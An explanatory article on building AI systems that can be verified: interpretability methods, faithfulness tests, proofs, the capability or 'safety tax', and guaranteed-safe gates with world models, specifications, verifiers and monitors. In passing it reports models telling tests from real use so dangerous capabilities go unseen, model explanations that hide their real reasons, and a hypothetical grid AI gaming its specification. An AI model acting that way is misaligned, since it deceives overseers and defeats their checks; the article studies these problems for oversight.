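# Designing AI systems so that they can be verified, and what it costs in capability

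## What it means to build an AI system for checking

Verification is the work of establishing that a system does what it should. For most AI systems, this takes the form of auditing afterward. Developers train a model to perform as well as possible, without considering how anyone will check it, and then they or outside evaluators test it and look inside it for faults.

To build an AI system for checking, the designer decides early what someone will need to confirm about the system, then shapes the system or the machinery around it so that confirming it is feasible. Chip engineers have long verified their designs as they develop them, and computer scientists call the ideal "correct by construction". A system built this way is usually less capable than an ordinary one built with the same resources, and the difference is called the capability cost.

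### Networks, weights and activations

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic, arranged in layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each one by a stored number called a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The output, called the neuron's activation, goes to the next layer. A common choice of function, the ReLU, turns any negative sum into zero and leaves a positive sum unchanged. For example, if a neuron uses the ReLU and has weights of 0.5 and −1, inputs of 4 and 1 give a sum of 1, so it outputs 1. Inputs of 1 and 4 give a sum of −3.5, so it outputs 0. The weights stay fixed once training ends, while the activations change with the input.

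A language model takes in text as a series of short pieces, called tokens, and gives a probability for every token that might come next. Training loss measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. The loss at each position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the training loss is the average over the text. The loss at a position is 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave one hundredth. The training program calculates how a slight change in each weight would change the loss, adjusts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this over enormous amounts of text.

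Nobody writes the resulting rules by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes how early layers in an image model may come to detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects. An ordinary network is also dense, meaning that nearly all its weights are nonzero, so almost every neuron in one layer affects almost every neuron in the next.

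### Why the weights do not reveal the behaviour

A developer can inspect every weight in a trained network and repeat every calculation. *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, by the AI company Anthropic, says researchers still do not know why the network behaves as it does, which makes it "hard to certify that a model is truly safe".

An obvious way forward is to go through the neurons and write down which concept each one stands for. The trouble is that many neurons respond to several things with no apparent connection. The standard explanation is superposition: a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so that the concepts overlap. (A dimension here is one number in a layer's list of activations.)

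*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a case with three concepts in two dimensions. The concepts could be French text, dogs and chemistry. The layer's two activations are the coordinates of a point on a plane, and each concept has an arrow of length 1 from the origin, with 120 degrees between neighbouring arrows. The French arrow ends at (1, 0), the dogs arrow at (−0.5, 0.87) and the chemistry arrow at (−0.5, −0.87). The layer stores a text by adding the arrows of the concepts present. To read a concept back, the next layer multiplies each stored number by the matching coordinate of that concept's arrow, adds the two products, and applies a ReLU.

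| Concepts in the text | Stored numbers | Readout: French, dogs, chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| French only | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| French and dogs | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

A concept that appears alone is recovered perfectly, because its overlap with the other two arrows is negative and the ReLU sets negative values to zero. When two concepts appear together, each is recovered at half strength. When all three appear, their arrows cancel out, and no method of reading the stored numbers can distinguish a text containing all three concepts from a text containing none. Inspecting the first stored number also reveals little, because a value of −0.5 could mean dogs or chemistry.

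The arrangement works best when concepts are rare, because two are then seldom present at once. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training tiny networks to represent five concepts of unequal importance in two dimensions. When every concept was always present, the network kept only the two most important. When each concept was absent 80 percent of the time, it kept four, arranged in opposite pairs. At 90 percent it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Large networks have room for far more concepts, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how far their results apply to real networks.

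That doubt is now an open dispute. In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known early examples. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata offers this as a working hypothesis, and the figure depends on what counts as a single job.

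Much of the newer evidence comes from ablation, which means switching off part of a network, or fixing its value, to see what that part contributes. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used ablation to study what neurons add to a model's output, as opposed to what makes them fire. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases sampled. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the specialised blocks of another Qwen model raised its loss by only 2.9 percent. The paper still concedes that some neurons mix unrelated concepts.

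In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) counted the neurons that each of 23 open models had to keep to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9 percent. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number kept per token rose about twentyfold. So even if most neurons are legible, a reviewer of a larger model has many more to read, and labeling each one would not show how they will combine on an untested input.

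### Auditing a finished model

An auditor can test a model's behaviour from outside by giving it questions, tasks or attacks and grading the responses. Good results are an imperfect guide to how the model will perform in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between a model's performance on tests before release and its usefulness or risk afterwards. It also notes that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which could let a dangerous capability go unnoticed.

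The simplest tool for examining a model from inside is a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's activations whether a named property holds, such as whether the text is in French. The auditor has to choose the property in advance and supply labelled examples. A probe's failure is also only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the property. Suppose a network stores two independent, equally rare concepts on a single line, one as +1 and the other as −1. Shi and colleagues calculate that a purely linear probe can account for at most half the variation in either concept. A probe that includes a ReLU accounts for about 99 percent when each concept appears in one input in a hundred.

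Feature extraction does not need labels. It usually relies on a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few of them. Ideally, each direction matches one concept. Because the sum only approximates the original activations, the auditor studies a slightly inaccurate copy of them.

After finding concepts, an auditor may look for a circuit, a small part of the network that carries out one identifiable task. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced circuits directly through neurons and found that neurons were as sparse a basis as extracted features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training,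 though they usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

These tools support claims of very different strength, which are easy to confuse. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels. At the lowest, the activations improve predictions of a concept. Further up, replacing the activations with a reconstruction leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, or altering the concept changes the behaviour by the claimed route. At the highest, the account correctly predicts the results of experiments that were not used to construct it. Only evidence near the top gives good grounds for calling an explanation faithful, meaning that it describes the computation the model really performs. Experiments support this caution. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses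 can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

### What testing cannot cover

Testing can reveal faults in a system, but it cannot show that none remain. *Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970) gives the example of a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. The circuit has 2⁵⁴ possible pairs of inputs, about 18 quadrillion, and trying them all at some tens of microseconds each would take more than 10,000 years. A tester who treats the circuit as a black box can therefore try only a sample, which may miss whole classes of awkward cases.

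With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a language model has about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of just ten tokens, which is too many to test. Testing a sample can still support statistical claims. If 3,000 inputs drawn at random from real use produce no failures, one can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate in such use is below about one in a thousand. This inference does not hold if real use shifts, an attacker picks the inputs, or the model behaves differently under test.

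Larger programs are also less likely to be correct. Dijkstra reckoned that if a program has N parts, each correct with probability p, the whole is correct with a probability of something like p to the power N. For a thousand parts, each with a 99.9 percent chance of being correct, that is only about 37 percent. He concluded that how far anyone can establish a program's correctness depends critically on its internal structure. Programmers therefore had to structure programs so that their correctness could be convincingly demonstrated, which is the idea behind design for checking.

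### Proofs and proof checkers

The most convincing demonstration is a proof, and Dijkstra gives a small one. His program fragment halves a number d and then, if the new d is no larger than another number r, subtracts it from r. He proves that if 0 ≤ r < d at the start, the same is true at the end. For example, if r = 13 and d = 20, d becomes 10 and r becomes 3.

The general proof starts from the fact that after the halving, r is less than twice the new d. Either r is already less than d, and the program leaves it unchanged, or r lies between d and 2d, and subtracting d brings it down to between 0 and d. These two cases cover every pair of numbers, which testing could not do. But writing such proofs is laborious. For another loop, a single line long, Dijkstra needed a much longer proof and admitted that its "pomp and length" infuriated him.

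In a formal proof, the author states the claim in a language with an exact grammar, and every step must follow from axioms or earlier steps by one of a fixed list of rules. A small program called a proof checker can therefore check the proof, accepting it only if every step is valid. Finding a proof may take great ingenuity, but checking one is mechanical, so the reviewer need not trust the person or AI system that found it. The reviewer still has to trust the checker, and also the wording of the claim, because the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

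For a system that acts in the world, the claim has three parts: a description of the system, a description of its surroundings, and a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. For a car that brakes automatically when its camera network detects an obstacle, a usable specification is "The car always keeps a minimum distance from other objects." "The network recognises every pedestrian" would not work, because nobody can define a pedestrian exactly in terms of pixels. Engineers can instead specify the behaviour of the whole car and work back to what the camera network has to get right. Even then, the proof covers only the roads, weather and drivers that the description of the surroundings allows for.

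### Proving a property and understanding a mechanism

You can prove something about a network without understanding it. If each input to the earlier neuron, with weights of 0.5 and −1, lies between 0 and 1, the sum must lie between −1 and 0.5, and the output between 0 and 0.5. These bounds hold for infinitely many inputs, and deriving them doesn't require knowing what the neuron represents. Software can calculate such bounds layer by layer and prove that an output never crosses a given threshold, without explaining why the network gives the answers it does.

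It is also possible to understand part of a system without proving anything about its behaviour. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in one of Meta's Llama models that promotes the word "John" both for a password-cracking program named John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Knowing this, a reviewer can predict some of the model's behaviour and has an idea of where to look when it gets a name wrong, but can't guarantee what it will do on the next prompt. Designers who need a guarantee will therefore build different systems from those who need an explanation.

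### Where a check can be built in

Designers have tried six main places.

| Place | What the designer builds | What there is to check |
|---|---|---|
| Around the system's actions | A gate that blocks an action unless a proof shows that it meets the specification, given a world model (a mathematical description of how actions affect the surroundings) | The proof, the specification and the world model |
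| In the work it delivers | A requirement that a program or a piece of mathematics arrive with its own proof | The proof, by machine; the statement, by a person |
| In the mathematics of the network | Training that keeps bounds on the outputs tight and cheap to compute | A bound that covers every input in a stated range |
| In the internal representation | A concept bottleneck: a layer of human-named concepts through which predictions must pass | The concepts behind each prediction |
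| In the wiring | Training that sets most weights to zero, or that divides the network into modules | Small circuits, or one module at a time |
| In the division of the task | Factored cognition: splitting a task into small, mostly independent subtasks | Each step, and the way the steps combine |

Developers can gate an ordinary network's actions, or require proofs with the work it delivers, while its insides remain opaque. Changes to a network's mathematics, representation or wiring generally affect training itself, where they can reduce capability most directly.

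*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful test of whether transparency is built into a design that aims at understanding. The readable parts must lie on the path of the computation, so that changing them changes the output. A network that displays concepts but computes its answer some other way would fail. Some designs pass only in part because they let information bypass the named concepts through a side channel to preserve performance. Models that were transparent by construction used to be too weak for demanding language tasks. Gao and colleagues believe that newer designs can stay competitive, though they report a trade-off for every design principle they review, including slower training and a narrower range of functions that a network can express.

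## Stating what must be shown and measuring the price

Before choosing where to build in a check, a designer has to decide what the check should establish and how to measure the capability lost by adding it. Calling a system "safe" or "interpretable" doesn't settle either question, because each word covers several claims.

### Four kinds of claim

Take a neural network that recommends insulin doses in a hospital. Its buyers might want to establish any of four things:

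- A property that holds for all inputs: whatever the patient's record contains, the system never recommends more than 20 units.
- A bound on the probability of harm: fewer than one recommendation in 100,000 injures a patient.
- A true account of why one output appeared: this patient's dose was high because of this morning's blood test, and the ward she was in played no part.
- The absence of a capability: nobody can use the network to work out whether a patient has HIV.

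Only a proof can support the claim that no record produces a dose above 20 units, because a single dose of 21 would refute it. The proof is trivial if the designer adds a line of ordinary code that replaces any larger dose with 20, since the claim then holds whatever the network does. But 15 units may still be far too much for a small child, so we can infer little about the rate of harm from the cap.

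To bound that rate, testers need a random sample of real patients and a reliable way to tell when a dose has injured someone. If the true rate is p, the chance of n harmless doses in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so 95 percent confidence again takes about 3/p doses without an injury, or 300,000 in this example. A designer with a good world model could calculate the probability instead, but errors in the model would carry over into the bound. Even a correct bound limits only the average rate, so this one would still hold if the network injured every patient with a condition that affects one person in 200,000.

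An explanation of one output describes how the network produced it. A network that based its recommendations only on the ward might still have recommended the right dose for this patient, and neither the cap nor the trial would reveal that it had used nothing else. But even a perfect explanation of why the network recommended an overdose would not prevent it from recommending another.

The claim that a network lacks a capability is usually the hardest to support. Testers who fail to extract a patient's HIV status have shown only that they couldn't do it. Someone else may succeed with a better method or by training the network further. The claim therefore has to specify which attackers it covers, what access they have and how much effort they can make. Explanations of the network's ordinary outputs help little, because they leave out abilities the network didn't use. A design that keeps the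 information out can support the claim better, for instance by removing both the HIV field and the list of medicines from every record.

### What makes an explanation faithful

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness to the model's actual computation from its plausibility, or how convincing people find it. In one example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may act on considerations that had no influence on the prediction.

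An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it because they would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, even though the highlights don't show how the system reached its answers. So neither people's opinion of an explanation nor their success in using it proves that it is faithful.

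Jacovi and Goldberg apply the same standard to designs that promise transparency as to explanations of finished models. Some researchers treated attention, which a language model uses to weigh the tokens in its input, as inherently interpretable until later work cast doubt on that.

Stronger claims about how a model works also need stronger evidence. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. An auditor who can predict refusals from one layer's activations has found a correlation, which doesn't show that the model uses that information. Altering the activations and seeing refusals change shows that they affect refusals under the conditions tested, but not that they are the model's only refusal mechanism or that the effect will survive a new kind of attack.

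A claim about why one output appeared is stronger still, because it implies what the model would have produced from the same prompt if something inside it had been different. Joshi and colleagues consider most such claims unverifiable without controlled data. An auditor can at least rerun the prompt with a particular edit to the model's internal numbers, but it is harder to know whether those numbers represented the concept in the explanation and nothing else.

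### Testing by intervention and prediction

One general test of an explanation is to change a piece of information in the input and see whether the effect on the output matches the explanation. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) applied this test to a medical question. The patient's mental status on arrival had the largest effect on a Claude model's answers, scoring 0.32 against 0.10 for the next most influential item, but the model never mentioned mental status in its explanations.

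Another test is whether the explanation helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on new inputs. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 language models questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and asked each model to explain its answer. Other models then predicted its answer to a similar case that differed in at most two details, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

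gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 percent, for example, the gain is 9 of the 30 possible points, or 30 percent. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 percent. But between 5 and 15 percent of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the new case wrong. GPT-5.2 chose to let a car run into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved into the men.

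This test checks only part of what "faithful" means. An explanation can pass by summarising the model's behaviour well, even if the computation behind that behaviour is quite different from the one it describes.

### Testing by ablation

When an explanation names parts of the network, an auditor can test it by ablation. Suppose it claims that a certain circuit produces a behaviour. The circuit is sufficient if the behaviour survives when the auditor keeps the circuit and replaces the activations everywhere else, and necessary if removing the circuit destroys the behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) lists sufficiency and necessity among four standard measures. The other two are how far the circuit's output probabilities depart from the full model's and what share of the network's connections the circuit contains. The share matters because the whole network always passes the sufficiency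 test.

A stricter method, causal scrubbing, uses the explanation to choose the replacements. If a component supposedly registers only whether a text is in French, replacing its activation with one from another French text should not change the behaviour.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes strict necessity and sufficiency as hard to achieve, partly because networks often contain redundant pathways. If either of two neurons can carry a signal alone, switching off just one changes nothing, so a tester who switches them off one at a time will conclude that neither is necessary.

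Results also depend on what the auditor substitutes for the missing activations. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) showed this for a well-known circuit. The circuit generally scored lower with activations from other prompts than with averages, and its score rose with the number of prompts averaged.

There is also no agreement on how strict the test of an explanation should be. According to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), if the test is too lenient, explanations of separate parts may not combine into a coherent whole. If it is too strict, an adversary can use random interference in unused parts of the network to defeat an explanation that researchers would regard as valid. The paper tentatively proposes requiring explanations to be robust to the ablations that people would realistically perform.

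Auditors also need limits on how they translate between a network and its explanation. To test whether a network follows a simple algorithm, an auditor can match the network's activations to the algorithm's variables and swap them between inputs. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network fits any algorithm perfectly if the matching is unrestricted. It also reports experiments with over 80 percent agreement on networks with random weights.

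*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) tests seven measures that researchers use to judge whether written explanations are faithful. Zaman and Srivastava edited a model's knowledge in two ways, so that one version would deny that Rihanna is a singer because it took her for a researcher, and the other because it took her for a lawyer. A good measure should prefer the explanation that matches the edit. All seven often failed to beat random guessing. One of them was a prediction test, in which an observer predicted the answer to the original question. This is easier than predicting answers in the new cases that Mayne and colleagues used.

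A designer who promises faithful explanations should specify, before training begins, the inputs and interventions that will be used to test them and the score they must reach. That score should be less than perfect, because an explanation simpler than the computation must leave something out. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend judging faithfulness by degree, separately for each task and kind of input.

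### Yardsticks for capability cost

The designer's other decision is how to measure the capability cost. Each of the usual yardsticks leaves something out.

| Yardstick | What the designer compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at equal compute | How well each model predicts text after the same amount of training computation | Failures on rare, difficult tasks, which barely change the average |
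| Compute multiplier | How much training computation each model needs to reach the same loss | Any change in the relation between compute and loss at larger scales |
| Benchmark gap | Scores on the same tests | Abilities outside the tests, and differences on tests that are too easy or too hard for both models |
| Running cost | Computation, money or time per answer | The cost of development |
| Human labour | Hours spent writing specifications, labelling concepts or reviewing results | Whether those hours recur with every new model |
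| Narrowing of tasks | Which of the ordinary system's jobs the checkable one can do at all | How much the lost jobs mattered |

Leike, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, proposes converting a drop in performance into the extra computation a model would need, when answering, to make up for it. A model that must always produce two answers and pick the better one needs 100 percent more computation. A model that needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks needs 30 percent more. (Leike gives 40 percent, which counts all four attempts instead of the three extra ones.) The conversion fails when no number of attempts restores the lost ability.

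Labour is different because much of it is a one-off expense. Leike guessed that developing InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback, cost roughly 5 to 20 percent as much as developing GPT-3, the model it was based on. Most of that effort would have been about the same for a model ten times larger or smaller.

### Converting loss into compute

A 3 percent increase in loss is easier to judge when converted into a compute multiplier. In a set of ordinary language models that the company Guide Labs trained for *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), loss fell roughly as compute to the power −0.060, so doubling compute cuts loss by only about 4 percent.

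Suppose a checkable design improves with compute at the same rate, but its loss is 3 percent higher. To catch up, it needs k times the compute, where k to the power 0.060 equals 1.03. This gives

k = 1.03^(1/0.060) ≈ 1.6

For a design with 10 percent higher loss, the multiplier k is 1.10^(1/0.060), or about 4.9. At 20 percent it is about 21. The multiplier is also sensitive to the exponent, and changing −0.060 to −0.050 would raise it to 6.7 for a 10 percent gap.

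This calculation ignores irreducible loss, which remains however much compute a developer uses, because text can't be predicted perfectly. Guide Labs estimated this floor at 1.857 for its ordinary models. Suppose a curve levels off at that floor and has a slope of −0.060 where the loss is 2.5. At that point, a design that is 3 percent behind again needs 1.6 times the compute to catch up. Where the ordinary model has reached a loss of 2.0 on the same curve, closing a 3 percent gap takes about 4.5 times the compute, because so little reducible loss is left. The same percentage gap can therefore take more compute to close as models improve.

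The formula also holds only within the range of the models used to fit it. When Guide Labs extended a simple power law from small interpretable models to one with 8 billion weights, the law predicted a loss of about 2.25, but the actual loss was 2.72. A formula that included a floor on the loss came closer, predicting 2.61.

### The alignment tax

AI safety researchers have long discussed a related tradeoff in alignment, which means making an advanced AI system pursue the right goals. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, argued that alignment would take extra code and testing and would rule out some shortcuts. He proposed that a careful project would take at least 50 percent longer than one that cut every corner, or two years longer if that was less. Wiktionary traces the term "alignment tax" to an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano,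 who credited Yudkowsky with the idea. The term now covers lost performance and extra computation as well as time. The LessWrong entry *Alignment Tax* describes one extreme as "No Tax", where an aligned system performs just as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one.

The tax a developer can bear depends on how the system will be used. Leike thought that even 10 percent might be prohibitive in a competitive market, where customers can easily switch. For AI systems that do safety research, he thought a tenfold or even hundredfold cost could be acceptable. If the research would otherwise take 1 percent of a new model's development budget, a tax of 1,000 percent raises that share to only 11 percent.

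In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured such a loss of capability in models trained to reason at length before answering. They gave one of these models extra training on 1,000 examples of refusing harmful requests, using two different sets of examples.

| Model | Average score on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers to harmful questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
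| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With long reasoning before each refusal | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| With short, fixed reasoning before each refusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

The short refusals made the model much safer, but it lost more capability than reasoning training had added. Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable when models are built this way. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) goes further, including the word "inevitably" in its definition of the tax.

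Later results suggest that much of the loss in reasoning accuracy came from the training data. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers rewrote safety examples to resemble the model's own output. Compared with standard training, this improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2 percent on the short-refusal set and 21.2 percent on another, while maintaining safety. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as any drop in reasoning performance after safety training, so the tax is zero if performance holds steady or rises.

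*Value Alignment Tax* (2026) uses "tax" for the way training a model towards one value shifts its other values, rather than for lost capability.

A safety tax differs from the capability cost of a checkable design because safety training does not in itself make a model easier to check. Researchers can measure the tax by comparing a model before and after a short period of extra training. To measure the capability cost, they often have to train two models from scratch, which is far more expensive and leaves more room for an unfair comparison.

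### How cost figures mislead

Comparing a checkable design with a poorly trained ordinary model is the simplest way to understate how much capability it gives up, so both models need equally careful tuning. Suppose a developer stops training the ordinary model too early, or chooses its settings badly, and its loss ends up 3 percent higher than it should be. A checkable model that only matches that loss will seem to need no extra compute, though by the earlier conversion its true compute multiplier is about 1.6.

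Counting only nonzero weights can similarly make a sparse network look more efficient than it is. A network with a billion weights, all but 10 million of them zero, may easily outperform a dense model with 10 million weights. But many training methods require the developer to store and adjust all billion weights, and ordinary AI chips save little time on zeros scattered through a calculation. The nonzero count is a reasonable guide to how much a reviewer has to read, but it can greatly understate the computing resources needed to train the network.

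Differences in training data can distort the comparison even when both models use the same compute. If a larger language model labels the concepts in a checkable model's training text, the checkable model gets help that the ordinary one does not, and the compute total may omit the labelling. The choice of data can have a large effect. Huang and colleagues used two sets of 1,000 refusal examples each. The first lowered reasoning accuracy by 7 percentage points and the second by 31, though the second also made the model much safer.

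Results from tiny models are a poor guide to the overhead and loss of capability at full size. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the added concept components made up about 89 percent of all weights in a model at the 10-million scale but only about 4 percent in the 8-billion-weight model, so a test on the smallest models would exaggerate the overhead. Such tests can also miss a loss of capability on difficult tasks, because tiny models fail at those tasks whatever their design.

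Finally, a developer can shift the burden onto users, who may have to write specifications, wait for checks or find another tool when the system refuses a legitimate request. Standard benchmarks rarely measure these burdens. Leike gives the example of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, whose safety measures made some legitimate uses harder. Two competitors with fewer restrictions became more widely used, though he notes that they differed in other ways too. To measure the burden on users, an evaluator would have to follow real jobs from start to finish, recording how much time users spent and which jobs they gave up on.

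## Guarding an AI's actions with a world model, a specification and a verifier

A designer can limit what an opaque AI system does by putting a gate between its outputs and the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out a general plan for such gates in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (May 2024). They call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee built from a world model, a specification, and a verifier that establishes how well the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

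The definition allows weaker guarantees than the name suggests. A guarantee can be a proof that the system never breaks the specification, an upper limit on the probability that it will, or an estimate of that limit that improves with more computation. Each holds only relative to the world model.

Developers can build the AI behind the gate however they like. They could instead try to make the AI's own decision-making readable and prove things about it. Dalrymple and colleagues suspect that this is often harder, though they accept that it may depend on the field. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a program that plays chess well.

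### The world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can read |
| 2 | A machine-learned range of causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough weight to models that humans have proposed |
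| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |

Level 5 sounds extravagant, but the cap on insulin doses in the previous section reaches it, provided the computer runs the code correctly.

Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars. A handwritten model of an economy or an ecosystem may never be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write the world model as a readable program, or having neural networks learn a range of theories from data.

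People are especially hard to model both accurately and readably. A designer can avoid predicting them by listing everything they might do, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the specification to hold in every case. This is safe but can be very restrictive. For example, a car that had to allow for any pedestrian stepping out at any moment would have to drive very slowly on most streets.

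A world model should also include the chance that it is wrong. Suppose this chance is at most ε at each step and a proof covers n steps. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the real system then meets the specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one-minute steps and an ε of 0.1 percent, this lower bound is 94 percent for an hour but 24 percent for a day. Operators can keep the bound high by verifying a short period at a time and renewing the proof before it runs out.

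### The specification

Specifications have eight levels.

| Level | Specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | The verdicts of a pool of human judges |
| 2 | Ordinary language, which an opaque AI interprets |
| 3 | Handwritten formal rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to express |
| 4 | Formal logic in which neural networks supply the meaning of some human concepts |
| 5 | Formal rules that AI assembles from parts, all of which people have audited |
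| 6 | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive safety properties |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything humans might want, in every context |

Engineers routinely write formal rules for robots that must avoid collisions or drones that must stay inside a safe region. "Never give harmful advice" is much harder to formalise, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it. A designer could instead require only that a chatbot never give advice it believes is harmful, but checking that would need a reliable way to read its beliefs.

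A measurable stand-in for harm can fail when an AI optimises against it. If the rule for a power grid is that no customer loses electricity in the next hour, an AI could satisfy it by overloading equipment that will break tomorrow. The specification has to be more accurate when the planner is more capable.

A specification may also need to separate harm that the AI causes from harm that would have happened anyway. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) gives an example of a specification that limits the probability of an injury to someone who would have stayed unharmed if the AI had done nothing.

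### The verifier

For verifiers, Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish eleven levels, which run from no guarantee to a proof that people can read.

| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1–3 | Tests, which are improvised at level 1, standardised at level 2 and randomly varied at level 3 |
| 4–5 | An automated search for inputs that cause failures, using only the system's outputs at level 4 and its internal states as well at level 5 |
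| 6–7 | Methods that would eventually cover every possible input if they ran forever; level 7 tries the likeliest trouble spots first |
| 8 | The same, with a known limit on how much remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | An upper limit on the probability of failure that is certain to hold if the world model is right |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

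They consider level 8 the minimum for a strong guarantee. If the guarantee is a formal proof, level 9 is enough, because people only need to understand the proof checker, which can be a few hundred lines of code.

### One action, from proposal to execution

Suppose an AI that runs a regional power grid proposes to switch off a transmission line for an hour to save money by sending cheap wind power along another route. A neighbouring line would then carry more current and heat up, and if it got too hot, it would shut down and cause a power cut. The specification requires the chance of a power cut within the hour to be below 1 percent.

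1. The AI sends its proposal to the gate. It can't operate the switches itself.
2. The gate enters the proposal and the latest readings into the world model, which gives the temperatures that the neighbouring line might reach.
3. A program searches for a proof that the chance of a power cut is below 1 percent. This program can itself be an opaque AI, because nobody has to trust it. If it finds a proof, it submits the proof as a certificate.
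4. A proof checker goes through the certificate. If every step is valid, the gate switches off the line. Otherwise the line stays on.
5. For the next hour, a monitor compares the neighbouring line's temperature with the range in the world model. A reading outside that range means that the model is wrong somewhere, so the gate hands control to a simpler backup controller, which reconnects the line.

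The fallback needs as much thought as the gate. Leaving a line on is a safe default on most days, but switching off the controller of a moving car doesn't make the car safe. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes the black-box simplex architecture, which adds a backup controller and also makes the proof easier. The verifier has to show only that, over the next two steps or so, the system will stay in a state from which the backup controller can recover it, not that the advanced AI will always keep the system safe. If the verifier can't show this, the backup takes over while recovery is still possible.

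A runtime shield is software that checks actions in this way during operation and blocks or replaces the unsafe ones. The alternative is to prove before deployment that a controller will act safely in every situation it could encounter, which can take an exponential amount of computation. (A later section covers networks trained to make such proofs easier.) A shield only has to handle the current situation, but it must do so before the decision is due.

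### How caution about the model costs useful actions

Suppose the grid's engineers can't agree on how quickly the neighbouring line heats up. They have three candidate world models and weight each by how plausible it is.

| World model | Weight | Chance of a power cut | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow heating | 50% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Moderate heating | 45% | 0.4% | 0.18% |
| Fast heating | 5% | 3% | 0.15% |
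| Weighted average | | | 0.38% |

A gate that uses the average will approve the action, since 0.38 percent is below the 1 percent limit, but one that uses the worst case will block it, because the chance is 3 percent under the fast-heating model.

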